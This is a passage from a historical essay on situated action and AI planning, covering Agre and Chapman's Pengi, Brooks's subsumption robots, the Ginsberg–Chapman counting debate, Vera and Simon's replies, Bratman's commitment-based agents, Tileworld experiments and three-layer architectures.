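Agre and Chapman were building AI systems at MIT, and Suchman had introduced them to the sociology behind her argument. *What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman 1988) contrasts two views of using a plan. On the plan-as-program view, a planner works out the steps and a simple executive carries them out. The executive has no knowledge of the subject beyond what is in the plan. It is not allowed to substitute or rearrange steps, and it hands control back to the planner when it gets into trouble. On the plan-as-communication view, using a plan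 is like following directions in ordinary language. The user knows more or less what they are doing and why, and interprets the plan according to the situation while continually redeciding what to do.

Agre and Chapman's "What Are Plans For?" makes four objections to the plan-as-program view. The weakest is that planning is intractable. They cite Chapman's theorems, but Kambhampati and Nau later showed that the intractability theorem is less of a problem for planners than Agre and Chapman supposed. Their own alternative may not be any easier to compute, since they say that interpreting a plan can be arbitrarily complex.

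Unpredictable events are a more serious difficulty. Suppose someone is about to go through the kitchen door to fetch a pen. The door may be closed, or there may be a pen on a desk just outside. Agre and Chapman call the closed door a contingency and the nearby pen an opportunity, and either is a reason to change the plan. An executive can detect the closed door, because the plan requires an open one. It will probably miss the pen, because the plan does not mention that desk. PLANEX could benefit from good luck only if the luck made one of the facts in its table true. Sometimes every step is still possible but continuing is silly, as when someone already wearing shoes is about to put on trousers. An executive would need about as much knowledge as the planner to judge when a plan has stopped making sense.

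The third objection is that plans as programs have to be too detailed. No planner can specify every movement in a realistic setting, so the executive has to fill some in, and an executive with no understanding can fill in very little. One remedy was a library of subplans, which included programs such as Shakey's for getting through a doorway. Each subplan guarantees a result, so the planner can ignore the steps inside it. Agre and Chapman reply that subplans are very difficult to write because they have to work in all circumstances. They also doubt that complex activities divide neatly into subplans, because a small detail of the situation can affect the order in which a person should pursue the main goals.

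Their last objection concerns the link between the symbols in a plan and the things in the situation. A plan may include a step such as "put A on B", but something has to establish which objects A and B are. This would be easy if every object had a bar code, but recognizing one's own suitcase at an airport takes work, and any kind of knowledge may help. Shakey's builders had kept the problem small by furnishing its rooms with plain painted blocks.

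Suchman's tapes show a clear case of people having this trouble. The copier displayed an instruction to slide "the document cover" to the left. Several pairs thought this meant the whole lid, but it meant a sliding cover inside the lid. Closing the lid undid the previous step, so the copier displayed the instruction to open it again, and they got stuck in a loop. One pair reread the instructions, found that they had followed them all, and concluded that the machine must be about to do the rest by itself. The pairs who got out of the loop found the right cover, usually after repeating the steps and looking more closely at the machine.

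### Why replanning did not satisfy them

By 1988 researchers widely agreed that executing a plan blindly would fail in the real world. A common remedy was to have the executive call the planner again for a new plan whenever something went wrong. Agre and Chapman thought this preserved the original mistake, because the plan still described an ideal future and the executive still had to force the world to conform to it, so the world could appear only as an obstacle. They compared this to driving until the car hits something and only then changing direction.

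Agre thinks this rests on a general assumption that the world is fundamentally hostile and life is a series of problems to solve. He proposes instead that the everyday world is fundamentally benign and most of what people do in it is routine, so they can improvise with whatever is around them.

The complaint is a fair one against systems that replan only after a failure. It applies less to the loop in Nau's slides, where the robot replans after every action and so can use an opportunity as soon as its model includes it. Such a loop is close to the continual redeciding that Agre and Chapman recommend. The remaining dispute is whether each new decision requires working out a sequence of steps.

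Agre and Chapman suspected that much of the appeal of plans as programs came from the word "execution", which suggests following something to the letter. They traced the word's use in AI to *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, a 1960 book by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram that likened a plan to a computer program. Agre added that the three psychologists applied the word "Plan" as broadly as they could, and that anything people do can be described as planning if looked at in the right way. A theory of planning that fits any behavior can't predict what people will do, and Hubinger and colleagues noticed the same danger with objectives.

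### Directions to a subway station

Agre lived about three blocks from the Washington Street subway station in Boston, by a route that is hard to describe without a map. He and Chapman gave three people who did not know the area a single sentence of directions, and all three got there without difficulty. The sentence leaves a great deal to the walker:

| The directions | What the walker has to supply |
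|---|---|
| Turn left out of the door and go to the end of the street | "The door" is the front door of the building. After turning left, keep going that way. |
| Cross straight over Essex | This must be Essex Street, though no sign near the crossing gives its name. |
| Go left up the hill | Only one hill is in view from here. Getting to it takes a short detour to the right, around a fence. |
| Take the first right | A driveway and the entrance to a parking lot do not count. Cutting across the lot is fine. |
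| The station is on the left | What a subway entrance looks like |

The walker also has to know how to cross a road and when to disobey the directions. The street is often full of slush, garbage or dangerous-looking people, and a sensible person will not walk straight down it just to follow them. The missing sign bothered the three walkers, but they all crossed in the right place.

A short plan can work because the walker and the surroundings supply the rest. The walkers may still have made plans of their own, since each phrase gives them a landmark to reach and they could have planned a path to each one in turn. Agre and Chapman go further and suggest that every plan relies on countless shared understandings, and that using one's own plan is much like using someone else's. They present the second idea as a proposal for research, and an experiment in which three people found a station is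 little evidence for it.

They had other evidence that people interpret instructions freely. They videotaped experienced players of arcade games in which two people fight monsters in a maze. One player often shouts "Turn left!", but the other usually does not turn left immediately. There may be no doorway on the left yet, or she may first have to turn right and kill a monster that would otherwise shoot her in the back. One player went past the turning to collect an energy pod and came back. If the only possible turn is to the right, the listener may assume that her partner said the wrong word, and turn right without comment. In each case the response fits what the speaker wanted, even when it violates the literal instruction, and neither player treats it as disobedience.

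An instruction can also leave out the route. When Agre needed an X-ray, his doctor told him to walk to the hospital and ask around for the department, because its location was too complicated to explain. He found it by using a map in the entrance hall and following signs. The doctor had given him a goal and almost no plan, and had relied on the hospital to provide directions.

Agre attributes a walker's competence to experience. He walked to the subway on about 400 mornings and came to expect the puddles, the delivery carts and the fishy water outside a grocery without thinking about them. He offers such accumulated responses as a solution to the frame problem, by which he means the impossibility of proving in advance that an action will have no bad consequences. An experienced walker does not attempt the proof and worries only about what comes to mind. This is plausible for a familiar street,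 but less reassuring where a single mistake of a new kind could be fatal.

### Goals without plans, and activities that need them

The attack on plans as programs did not extend to goals. Agre and Chapman hold that an agent with no plan can engage in "sensible, organized, goal-directed activity". They cite their own program Pengi, which played a video game without making or following plans, and describe its activity as directed towards concrete goals, including winning.

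Agre and Chapman also say explicitly that many other activities do require plans. If the game got harder, they say, Pengi might have to consult a plan that explained how to handle a tricky situation or which enemies to attack when. The plan might be in natural language or something very like it, and it would not have to be exhaustive, because Pengi would already have some competence. To use such a plan, a program would have to understand language well enough to relate it to a changing scene, and Agre and Chapman had only begun work on that.

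In his thesis, from the same year, Agre calls the use of plans relatively peripheral. That may be true of the activities he examined, which he chose because they were routine. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks with many dependent steps, where a person cannot rely on having done nearly the same thing the day before.

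## Programs and robots that acted without plans, 1986 to 1991

Critics of planning also built systems that acted without plans. While Suchman was publishing her study, Agre and Chapman at MIT wrote a program that played a video game, and Rodney Brooks led a laboratory there that built mobile robots.

### A penguin, some bees and blocks of ice

*Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program that plays Pengo, an arcade game from the early 1980s that Chapman had rewritten from memory. The player steers a penguin around a board of ice cubes while bees chase it. A bee kills the penguin by getting next to it. The penguin and the bees can also kick a cube, which slides in a straight line until it hits something, killing any bee or penguin in its way. The bees sometimes turn at random, so a long plan would soon be out of date.

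Pengi has a simulated visual system and a central system that picks the next move. The visual system can put markers on a few objects at a time and keeps each marker on its object as the object moves. It reports yes-or-no facts about what it has marked, such as whether the bee or the penguin is closer to a cube. The central system is a network of logic gates with no memory, so all of Pengi's memory is in the markers. At each tick of the game clock, the gates take in the reports and output a direction to move in and whether to kick. They also control where the visual system looks next.

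A conventional program would give each bee a permanent name, such as BEE-34, and store facts about it under that name. Pengi instead uses descriptions such as "the bee I am chasing", which refer to whichever bee has that role at the moment. Agre and Chapman called this deictic representation, after the linguists' term for words like "this" and "now", whose meaning depends on context. Suppose the penguin, a cube and a bee are in a line. If the penguin is closer to the cube, it can get there first and kick the cube at the bee. If the bee is closer, the penguin has to get out of the way. The right move depends on which of them is closer to the cube and is the same for any bee.

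Deictic representations also save computation. STRIPS had to work out which objects to put into the blanks in its operators, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of objects. Spector points out in *Situated Activity* that deictic representations have no blanks to fill. The visual system has already marked the relevant bee.

### Why each system takes the last step

Agre and Chapman work through a position in which no cube is in line with the bee. But if the penguin kicks one cube to the right, that cube will slide into a second one and stop directly above the bee. The penguin can then go around to the top of the first cube and kick it down.

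A planner would find a four-step plan and hand it to an executive. Pengi may well make the same moves, but for different reasons:

| Move | Why the executive makes it | Why Pengi makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the left of the cube | It is step 1 | A second cube is in the right place to stop this one in line with the bee |
| Kick the cube right | It is step 2 | The same arrangement is there, and the penguin is now beside the cube |
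| Go to the top of the cube | It is step 3 | A cube near the penguin is in line with the bee |
| Kick the cube down | It is step 4 | A cube next to the penguin is in line with the bee, with nothing in between |

Pengi would make the last kick even if the cube had been above the bee from the start, because it keeps no record of how the cube got there. If the bee wanders off after the first kick, there is no plan for Pengi to abandon, and the gates produce whatever move suits the new arrangement. If another bee lines up with a cube, Pengi can go for that bee instead.

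Pengi chooses an action by what is true now, as PLANEX did with its table of kernels. But STRIPS worked out the conditions in PLANEX's table for each new plan, whereas Agre and Chapman worked out Pengi's in advance and built them in. A person still had to realize that a cube that stops above a bee is useful. Agre and Chapman accept that improvisation involves ideas about what might happen next. Pengi anticipates outcomes by looking for arrangements that usually lead to a good one, without simulating it.

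They call a recurring pattern of this kind a routine, and a routine can exist without anyone having represented it. In Marick's *An interview with David Chapman about the offloaded brain*, Chapman gives the example of a student household with mismatched bowls. People take a good bowl from near the top of the stack, wash it, and put it back on top. After a while the good bowls are all near the top, although nobody decided to sort them.

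In 1988 Agre and Chapman said Pengi played "a pretty decent game", although they had built only part of the network and it regularly did silly things in situations they had not wired it for. In the later interview, Chapman said it played much worse than a reasonably competent human, even though it could track more moving objects than a person can, which was unrealistic. They had expected to add many more routines, but they dropped the program because Agre had to finish his doctorate and Chapman wanted to take the research elsewhere.

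Pengi is therefore good evidence that a program can carry out a sequence of dependent steps without representing the sequence. It is much weaker evidence that the approach extends to harder activities, because its developers never got far enough to test that.

### Layers that each do something

Brooks began with robots rather than games. Most robot software divided the work into stages such as perceiving, modelling and planning, and no stage could make the robot do anything without the others. In 1986 he first described an alternative, the subsumption architecture, which divides the work into layers. Each layer connects sensors to motors and produces its own behaviour. The builders get the first layer working, then add another on top, leaving the first in place.

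Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, describes three layers in his first robot, Allen:

1. The first layer avoids collisions. It treats every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, and the force is stronger when the object is closer. The robot moves in the direction of the combined push. A separate reflex stops it if something is right in front.
2. The second layer wanders. About every ten seconds it picks a random heading, combines that with the push from nearby obstacles, and substitutes the result for the first layer's direction.
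3. The third layer explores. It looks for distant places and substitutes a heading towards one of them for the random heading.

With only its first layer, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurry away. Each added layer gave it another behavior while the first layer kept handling avoidance.

When one layer replaces another's messages with its own, Brooks calls it suppression. A layer can also inhibit another by blocking its messages without replacing them. Both effects wear off after about a tenth of a second, so a higher layer has to keep sending messages to stay in control. Even then, its control isn't complete, because an obstacle can force Allen off the heading that the third layer chose. That layer therefore uses closed-loop control. It tracks where the robot has actually gone from measurements of its movement and corrects the heading, without giving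 the robot a route to follow.

Brooks's slogan for this approach was "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that senses the right things often enough has less need for a stored copy. The slogan makes sense as a response to robots like Shakey, whose map could have boxes in the wrong places. But sensors detect only what is there now and within range, not what is behind a closed door or what would happen if the robot did something it has never tried.

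### Herbert and the drink cans

Herbert was a more ambitious robot that wandered around the laboratory's offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. Jonathan Connell programmed it for his doctoral thesis, *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*, using more than 40 independent behaviours spread over 24 small processors. Herbert had infrared sensors for avoiding obstacles, a laser that measured the shapes in front of it, and an arm with simple sensors on the hand.

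A programmer used to plans might have one module find a can and then tell another to pick it up. In Herbert, as Brooks describes it, none of these modules sent messages to each other. Each one read the sensors and sent commands to a network that settled conflicts over the motors. The robot picked up a can as follows:

1. The can finder recognized a can-like shape and drove the wheels until the arm was in front of it.
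2. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels. When the wheels stopped, the arm began to search.
3. When the arm's own sensors found the can, the arm moved the hand until there was a finger on each side.
4. The can broke an infrared beam between the fingers, and the hand closed.
5. Once the hand had grasped something, the arm pulled back.

Herbert then used a compass and its infrared sensors to bring the can home.

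The wheels stopping triggered the arm, and the broken beam triggered the hand. Because no module relied on a particular event coming next, if a person put a can straight between the fingers, the hand would close and the arm would pull back as usual. In Agre and Chapman's account, an executive would tend to miss this kind of opportunity. The same arrangement let the arm cope with many different cluttered desks.

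But each signal only stood in for what the designers cared about. Herbert's hand closed whenever anything broke the beam between its fingers, whether or not it was a can. This worked because, in the offices where Herbert operated, the object was usually a can.

### What the robots could and could not do

Other robots from the laboratory moved around well. Genghis, a six-legged robot, walked over rough ground and followed people by their body heat, without any central record of where its legs were. Tom and Jerry, two toy cars, chased moving objects using a program that fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates.

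The architecture also allowed maps. Maja Matarić programmed a robot called Toto to recognize landmarks such as walls and corridors as it moved. Each new landmark got its own small piece of network, linked to those of neighbouring landmarks. When someone pressed a button to choose a destination, a signal spread from that landmark through the links, and the robot used it to find its way. So Toto stored a model of its surroundings, although no single module held all of it. The slogan about the world is best read as advice to store little, since Brooks's own laboratory stored information when a task required it.

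Toto could find a route, but none of these robots could take an unfamiliar task and work out the steps. Brooks listed three other unsolved problems: getting more than about a dozen behaviours to cooperate productively, combining several sources of perception, and automating the design of new behaviours. Herbert already had more than 40 behaviours, so a dozen cannot have been a hard limit, but getting them to cooperate took careful work by hand. Brooks also had no guarantee that the parts would produce useful behaviour together.

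In "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990), Rodney Brooks defended his work by arguing that every approach has to start somewhere. Traditional AI had shown sophisticated reasoning in very simple worlds, and its supporters hoped it would carry over to messy ones. His robots did simpler things in messy worlds, and he hoped they would progress to more sophisticated tasks. He argued that nobody dismisses an elephant's intelligence because it cannot play chess. That is a fair defence of a research programme, but it leaves open whether the programme would ever produce the kind of reasoning that chess requires.

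### Ginsberg's counting argument

Matthew Ginsberg thought there was a mathematical reason why it would not. *Universal Planning* (Ginsberg, 1989) considers an agent that looks up its current situation in a table and takes the action listed there. Marcel Schoppers had called such a table a universal plan. Ginsberg classed Pengi as an approximate universal plan, meaning one that sometimes gives the wrong action.

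With n yes-or-no sensors, there are 2ⁿ possible situations. Three sensors give eight situations, and if the table specifies only whether to act in each, there are 2⁸, or 256, possible tables. Ten sensors give 1,024 situations, and the number of possible tables has 309 digits.

Nobody has to store the table as a list, since a circuit of logic gates might compute the same answers. So Ginsberg counts circuits too. With two inputs per gate, there are 16 types of gate, and each input can come from any sensor or any other gate. If the agent has a possible actions, this gives at most 16^g · (g + n)^(2g + a) different circuits with g gates, against (2^a)^(2ⁿ) possible tables. If g is small, there are far too few circuits to go round, so most tables need a big one. For a single action, his formulas give roughly these sizes:

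| Sensors | Situations | Gates needed for a typical table |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 60 |
| 20 | 1 million | 31,000 |
| 30 | 1 billion | 20 million |

Every ten extra sensors multiply the size of the circuit by several hundred, and a robot with a camera has many thousands of sensors.

Ginsberg's test case was to stack nine lettered blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks can be arranged in more than 362,880 ways, and a table of responses needs an entry for each. His other example was chess, where moving one piece by one square can completely change the best move, so nearby entries in the table have little in common. A human player can also plan to attack the queen and assume the opponent will save it, while a table has to include a response to every possible reply, including foolish ones.

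He accepted preparing for all the reasonably likely situations, and he thought Pengi's approach was entirely reasonable for a video game, where speed matters more than getting every move right. But he objected that such an agent cannot do better by thinking longer, so its designers' decisions permanently limit what it can do.

Ginsberg himself raises a weakness in the argument. A computer running a planner is also a collection of gates, so the same counting might seem to show that planning is impossible. His only answer is an intuition that people solve such problems by working out what to do, and that a program could do the same. That answer depends on the world being predictable enough to reason about.

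### Chapman's reply

*Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman 1989) replies that the counting argument is about arbitrary tables, and that it would also show vision to be impossible because an image has so many pixels. In the real world, many combinations of sensor readings never occur, and many of the rest call for the same response. A circuit that uses this structure can be exponentially smaller than the typical circuit in Ginsberg's count.

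Chapman's second point is that Pengi has state, meaning it retains something from one moment to the next. A table always gives the same action for the same readings, but Pengi may not, because its markers may be in different places. Chapman cites work by John Tsotsos showing that a little state can reduce the circuitry needed for vision from exponential in the number of pixels to proportional to it.

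He then solved the fruitcake problem. In a day, he wrote a program called Blockhead, which has a visual system like Pengi's and a central system of 152 gates. It copies any stack of lettered blocks it is shown:

1. Put a marker on the bottom block of the stack to copy.
2. Find another block with the same letter and mark it.
3. If there is anything on top of that block, move it to the table, one block at a time.
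4. Put the block on the new stack.
5. Move the first marker up one block. If it is now over empty space, stop. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Chapman shows the program working with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ possible arrangements, and says it acts correctly in all of them. The program can be so small because it ignores almost everything. For example, it clears junk off a block in the same way whatever the junk is, so it doesn't need separate entries for arrangements that differ only in their junk.

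There is an obvious comeback. Nils Nilsson had earlier solved the fruitcake problem with special sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move next, and Ginsberg was unimpressed, since the sensors were doing the hard part. Blockhead's visual system also does much of the work, and it reads the blocks' positions directly from the simulation instead of from an image. But its operations, such as moving a marker or checking what is under it, are general ones, and Chapman cites evidence that human vision has similar ones. (Reading letters is the exception, and he says colours would do instead.)

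Blockhead is in effect a circuit that implements the quick method of building towers from the bottom up. It shows that an agent without a planner can handle a huge number of situations if its designer knows a simple method that covers them all. Blockhead is not evidence that chess has such a method, and Chapman does not claim it is. He writes that the architecture Blockhead shares with Pengi suits an agent that has to move around and act in a world, but is "not good at solving problems". He also accepts that Pengi works in only one domain, does not improve with practice, and cannot recognize some kinds of new situation, though he thought learning might fix all three. His concessions are close to Ginsberg's view that the decisions of Pengi's designers limit what it can do.

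### Who chose the goals?

Agre and Chapman count winning among Pengi's goals, but no part of the network represents that goal or compares possible moves by how likely they are to lead to a win. Agre and Chapman imagined the routines they wanted and then designed gates to produce them. Brooks likewise emphasizes that his robots' behaviour looks goal-directed but comes from simpler parts that are not. The robots Tom and Jerry followed moving objects at a short distance because one layer drove them forward and another stopped them from hitting anything, but neither layer represented keeping that distance as a goal.

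These systems do contain smaller aims. "The bee I am chasing" partly describes what Pengi is doing, and Toto's network held a destination while the robot travelled to it. But neither Pengi nor Herbert used a stored objective to search for good actions, so the architecture claim is false of both.

The behaviour claim is partly true of them. Someone who assumes that Herbert is trying to collect cans can predict fairly well what it will do in an office full of desks, but not that its hand will close on a pencil. Pengi similarly made silly moves in situations for which its designers had not prepared a response. In both systems, the goal is a good guide to behaviour only in the situations that the designers had in mind.

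STRIPS and Herbert also differed in who could change their goals. A user could type in a new goal, and STRIPS could immediately search for a way to achieve it, provided its operators were adequate. To make Herbert collect staplers, an engineer would have to redesign the can finder and perhaps the hand.

Neither system is evidence for the pressure claim, because people designed the wiring and no training process selected it. Wiring produced by training has no designer who can explain what each part is for, as Agre and Chapman could for the gates in Pengi.

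## Replies to the critique and the hybrid architectures, 1987 to 1999

Agre, Chapman and Brooks had all accepted that their systems could not do some things people do. Their opponents argued that those things were a large part of intelligent behaviour, and that the systems differed less from earlier ones than they seemed to. In the same years, other researchers built machines that combined a planner with fast reactions.

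### What tea requires and a jigsaw does not

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) interprets Brooks as claiming that about 97% of human activity needs no concepts. For Kirsh, having a concept includes being able to recognize a property that several things share and to consider whether something else might have it too.

Kirsh accepts that much skilled activity does not require looking ahead. Someone doing a jigsaw doesn't need to, because they can tell whether a piece fits by looking closely or trying it, and a correct placement never spoils a later one. More generally, Kirsh holds that acting on the present situation works if an agent can perceive enough to choose well and no choice that looks right has irreversible bad effects later.

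Making tea for guests does not meet this condition. The number of guests determines how much water to boil and how many cups to get out. The best way to load the tray depends on what still has to go on it and on the route to the parlour. Once everything is laid out, perception can guide the pouring and stirring. Kirsh lists other activities that he thinks need more than perception:

- dealing with other agents whose behaviour one has to predict
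- preparing for events beyond the range of the senses
- following a recipe, or advice given from somebody else's point of view
- solving problems, such as rearranging a refrigerator to fit in a new pot
- creative activities such as conversation, which the surroundings do not prompt

Kirsh argues from examples and says he has only intuitions about whether people can retrieve such knowledge fast enough to use it while acting. But his condition explains the earlier results well. Chapman's Blockhead didn't need a planner because moving a block to the table never made the rest of its task impossible, whereas a chess move that looks good can lose the game ten moves later.

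### Is a marker on a bee a symbol?

In 1993 the journal *Cognitive Science* published a long exchange about whether the critics had found an alternative to traditional AI at all. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, argue that they had not, because Pengi and Brooks's robots are symbol systems too. (Herbert Simon had helped to invent means-ends analysis, the method behind STRIPS.)

They define a symbol as a pattern that a system can compare with other patterns and use to access whatever the pattern stands for. It doesn't have to be a word, and nobody has to be conscious of it. By this definition, Pengi's marker for "the bee I am chasing" is a symbol for whichever bee has that role, much as "she" stands for different people in different conversations. Brooks's robots also use symbols, because they turn sonar readings into numbers and the numbers into motor commands.

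Vera and Simon also show that a traditional program can act without a stored plan. Their example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks that get smaller towards the top. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. One program breaks the task into subgoals and keeps a list of those it has yet to achieve. It never looks at the puzzle, so if somebody moves a disk, it cannot recover. Another program keeps no such list and does the following:

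1. Find the largest disk that is not yet on the target peg, and aim to move it there.
2. If the move is legal, make it and go back to step 1.
3. If not, find the largest disk in the way, and aim to move that one to the peg not involved in the blocked move. Then go back to step 2.

With three disks on peg A and peg C as the target, the program's first goal is to move the large disk to C. The middle disk is in the way, so the next goal is to move it to B. The small disk blocks that move, so the program moves the small disk to C. It then checks the disks' positions and starts again. It finishes in seven moves, the fewest possible, and if somebody interferes, it continues from the new position.

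People new to the puzzle often use something like this method. With practice they tend to shift towards planning moves of whole stacks, whereas Agre's walker had to think less about the route each morning. Both can be true because the puzzle, unlike a walk to the subway, has a general rule that a practised solver can find.

Vera and Simon mention another result that counts against using the world as its own best model. Jill Larkin had written a program that made coffee by choosing each step from what was visible in the equipment. When she studied people's errors at the same task, 70 out of 100 occurred because they could not see something important, such as whether the pot was already full.

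### Plans for a canoe

Suchman's example was a canoeist who plans a route through rapids and then, once in the water, effectively abandons the plan and relies on skill. Vera and Simon reply that anyone who expects to abandon the plan would be foolish to set out. A good plan for rapids, they say, contains a rough path and ways of getting back to it. They regard most human plans as strategies, which determine each action from current information. A chess master, for instance, looks many moves ahead to choose only the next move, and thinks again after the opponent replies.

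This account of planning is sensible, but Agre and Chapman attacked a different one. A strategy in this sense is closer to a policy than to a plan-as-program. By defending planning in this form, Vera and Simon in effect concede that the plan-as-program is a poor model of how people act.

Suchman replied in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993), and Agre replied in *The Symbolic Worldview* (1993). Vera and Simon had described the critics as claiming that planning is irrelevant to everyday activity, a stronger claim than Suchman or Agre had made in their theses.

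Clancey (1993), in a reply also called *Situated Action*, objects to Vera and Simon's definition of a symbol. A cook reads and interprets a recipe, but nobody inside the cook's head reads the activity of the neurons. Clancey thinks Vera and Simon commit a category error by calling both the recipe's text and the neural activity symbols. They say, for example, that DNA represents information symbolically. Clancey answers that a biologist can read DNA as a code, but the organism that contains it does not interpret it as meaning anything. He also complains that a definition broad enough to cover vending machines, cats and people is little help to anyone designing a robot.

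Clancey does not deny that people make plans, or that symbolic programs can describe behaviour usefully. But he claims, following the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, that perception and movement develop together and shape each other, through neural structures that form during the activity. On this view, the brain does not perceive first, then reason, then move.

Much of the exchange was about what the words "symbol" and "plan" should cover. Pengi has the same gates and makes the same moves whether or not its markers count as symbols, so no experiment could settle whether they do. Nor could an experiment settle whether a plan that adapts at every step is still a plan. How the brain coordinates perception and movement is a factual question, but it belongs to neuroscience.

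The other real question was whether systems like Pengi could be extended to harder tasks. Vera and Simon point out that Pengi can see the whole board and controls only one penguin, so it never has to deal with anything out of sight or coordinate with a partner. They also report that researchers at their university had built indoor robots similar to Brooks's, which failed badly when taken outdoors. One team's experience doesn't prove that the approach is limited, but the critics had no system of their own to offer as a counterexample.

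### Plans that limit thinking

Suchman had left open how plans direct action if they don't determine it. The philosopher Michael Bratman proposed an answer in a 1987 book, and *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) developed it into a design for software. The paper starts from the fact that thinking takes time and the world can change in the meantime. Decision theory describes an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility. If a real agent tried to work out that action afresh at every moment, its information might be out of date before it finished.

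Bratman's solution is to treat a plan as a commitment. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting stops asking whether to go. They think about how to get there, ignore options that would make them miss it, and assume in their other plans that they will be there. So one of a plan's main uses is to reduce further thinking.

This works only if plans are fairly stable and consistent with each other. They should also be partial, because working out details about the distant future is often a waste of effort. A person can decide to buy a book and leave the route and the method of payment until later. If they then plan to spend all their cash on lunch, the two plans conflict only if they have already decided to pay for the book in cash. Suchman had also argued that plans are better for being vague. Bratman adds that a vague plan can still control behaviour by determining which problems the agent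 has to solve next and ruling out some of the answers.

The software design has four steps:

1. One component proposes ways to fill in existing plans, and another proposes new options when the agent's surroundings change.
2. A compatibility filter rejects options that conflict with existing plans. It has to be much quicker than full deliberation, so it might check only whether two activities overlap in time.
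3. A filter override works alongside it. If a conflicting option meets certain conditions, such as a large saving, the override reopens the existing plan.
4. The agent deliberates about whatever options remain and adds its choice to its plans.

An agent of this kind could notice the pen on the nearby desk, which Agre and Chapman's executive would miss, and propose picking it up as a new option. The filters would then determine whether the agent thought about it further.

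The difficulty is in setting the override. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders a plan because of a conflicting option, and bold when it doesn't. They imagine a repair robot called Rosie that has come to replace the picture tube of a broken display and has brought a new tube along:

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Was that worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, it saves a tube |
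| The old tube is repairable, which is slightly better | Reconsiders at length, and repairs it | No, the thinking cost more than it gained |
| The old tube is repairable but will soon fail again | Reconsiders, and replaces it anyway | No, the thinking changed nothing |
| There is a spare tube in the room, worse than Rosie's | Carries on | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing them would be easy | Carries on | No, it misses a cheap improvement |
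| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would delay important work | Carries on | Yes |

No override can get all these cases right. To reconsider exactly when it was worthwhile, the robot would have to know the result of its deliberation beforehand, and then it could change its plan without deliberating. Designers can only choose which mistakes the robot makes more often. For example, Rosie should be quick to reconsider replacing a tube if tubes are expensive, but should rarely reconsider which tube to use if they are much alike.

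Rosie sometimes passes over an option that it would have preferred on reflection. The optimizer model, in which Rosie always picks the best action, gives wrong predictions in those cases. But a well-set override makes such lapses rare when a lot is at stake, so the model should be most reliable for the decisions that matter most, provided that the designer anticipated those decisions.

Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky of SRI had already described a working program along similar lines in 1987, the Procedural Reasoning System. *Planning Agents* calls it the first implemented belief-desire-intention architecture, a design that explicitly represents what an agent takes to be true, what it wants, and what it has committed to doing. The program has a library of procedures, each marked with the goal it serves and the circumstances in which it applies. When the program acquires a goal or detects a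 change, it picks a suitable procedure and starts on it. A step in the procedure may itself be a goal, and the program chooses how to achieve that goal only when it reaches the step, based on what is true at that point. Between steps it checks for new events, and it can suspend its current procedure if something urgent comes up.

People wrote the procedures in advance. The program could choose and combine them, but unlike STRIPS, it did not search for new sequences of actions. In that respect it depended on its designers' foresight much as Pengi did, although it stored its goals explicitly.

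### How often should an agent reconsider?

Researchers can test whether boldness improves an agent's performance. *Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world for such tests, in which a robot moves around a grid and earns points by filling holes with tiles while objects appear and disappear unpredictably. The experimenter can adjust both how the robot reasons and how the world behaves. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best way for the robot to decide when to think depends largely on the environment.

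In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested how often an agent should reconsider its plans, using a simplified Tileworld that changed at different speeds. Their bold agents finished each plan before making another, while their cautious agents constantly stopped to reconsider. The bold agents scored higher when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time thinking. When it changed quickly, the cautious agents did better because they noticed when a target had gone or a better one had appeared.

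A simple example shows why. Suppose a hole is ten moves away and making a plan takes as long as two moves. If the hole lasts, a bold agent, which plans only once, reaches it in the time of 12 moves, while a cautious agent, which plans before every move, takes the time of 30. But if the hole disappears just after the first move, the bold agent makes nine useless moves, while the cautious agent finds out the next time it plans.

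An agent that could check at almost no cost whether the hole was still there would have most of both advantages, which is the idea behind the filter override. The advantage of boldness also depends on planning being slow. If planning took no time, the cautious agent would arrive just as quickly and would never walk towards a missing hole. Planning was slow enough in 1972 for Fikes and colleagues to reject doing it after every step, but the faster the planner, the weaker the case for commitment becomes. (Language-model agents that keep written plans also have to settle how often to revise them.)

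These experiments are good evidence that no single level of commitment is best everywhere. They are weaker evidence about any particular robot, because the Tileworld has one kind of task and an agent loses only a few points by missing a hole.

### Three layers

A designer can build a machine from parts that work at different speeds, rather than choose one speed for the whole machine. Vera and Simon's two main examples of symbolic systems that could cope with a changing world were already built this way.

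Phoenix, a program that fought simulated forest fires, planned the movements of bulldozers over hours, while each bulldozer had reflexes that worked in seconds. If the wind changed, a bulldozer could retreat without waiting for the planner, which would detect this at its next routine check and revise its plan. Navlab, a driverless vehicle, could use a neural network to stay on the road, but the network could not decide to turn left to reach a destination. At such points another module overrode the network and gave control to a map-based navigator.

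Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, traces the three-layer design to the excitement that followed Brooks's first paper. Like Brooks's layers, it replaces the old division into stages, but it divides the software by how much each part remembers and how long it takes. Bonasso and Kortenkamp (1995), in *Characterizing an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*, describe a version with these layers:

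- The bottom layer is a set of reactive skills, such as moving to a point while avoiding obstacles. They connect sensors to motors and remember little or nothing.
- The middle layer is a sequencer, which switches sets of skills on and off to carry out a task. It remembers what it has done, but it does not search for plans.
- The top layer is a planner, which searches for ways to achieve goals and may take a long time over it.

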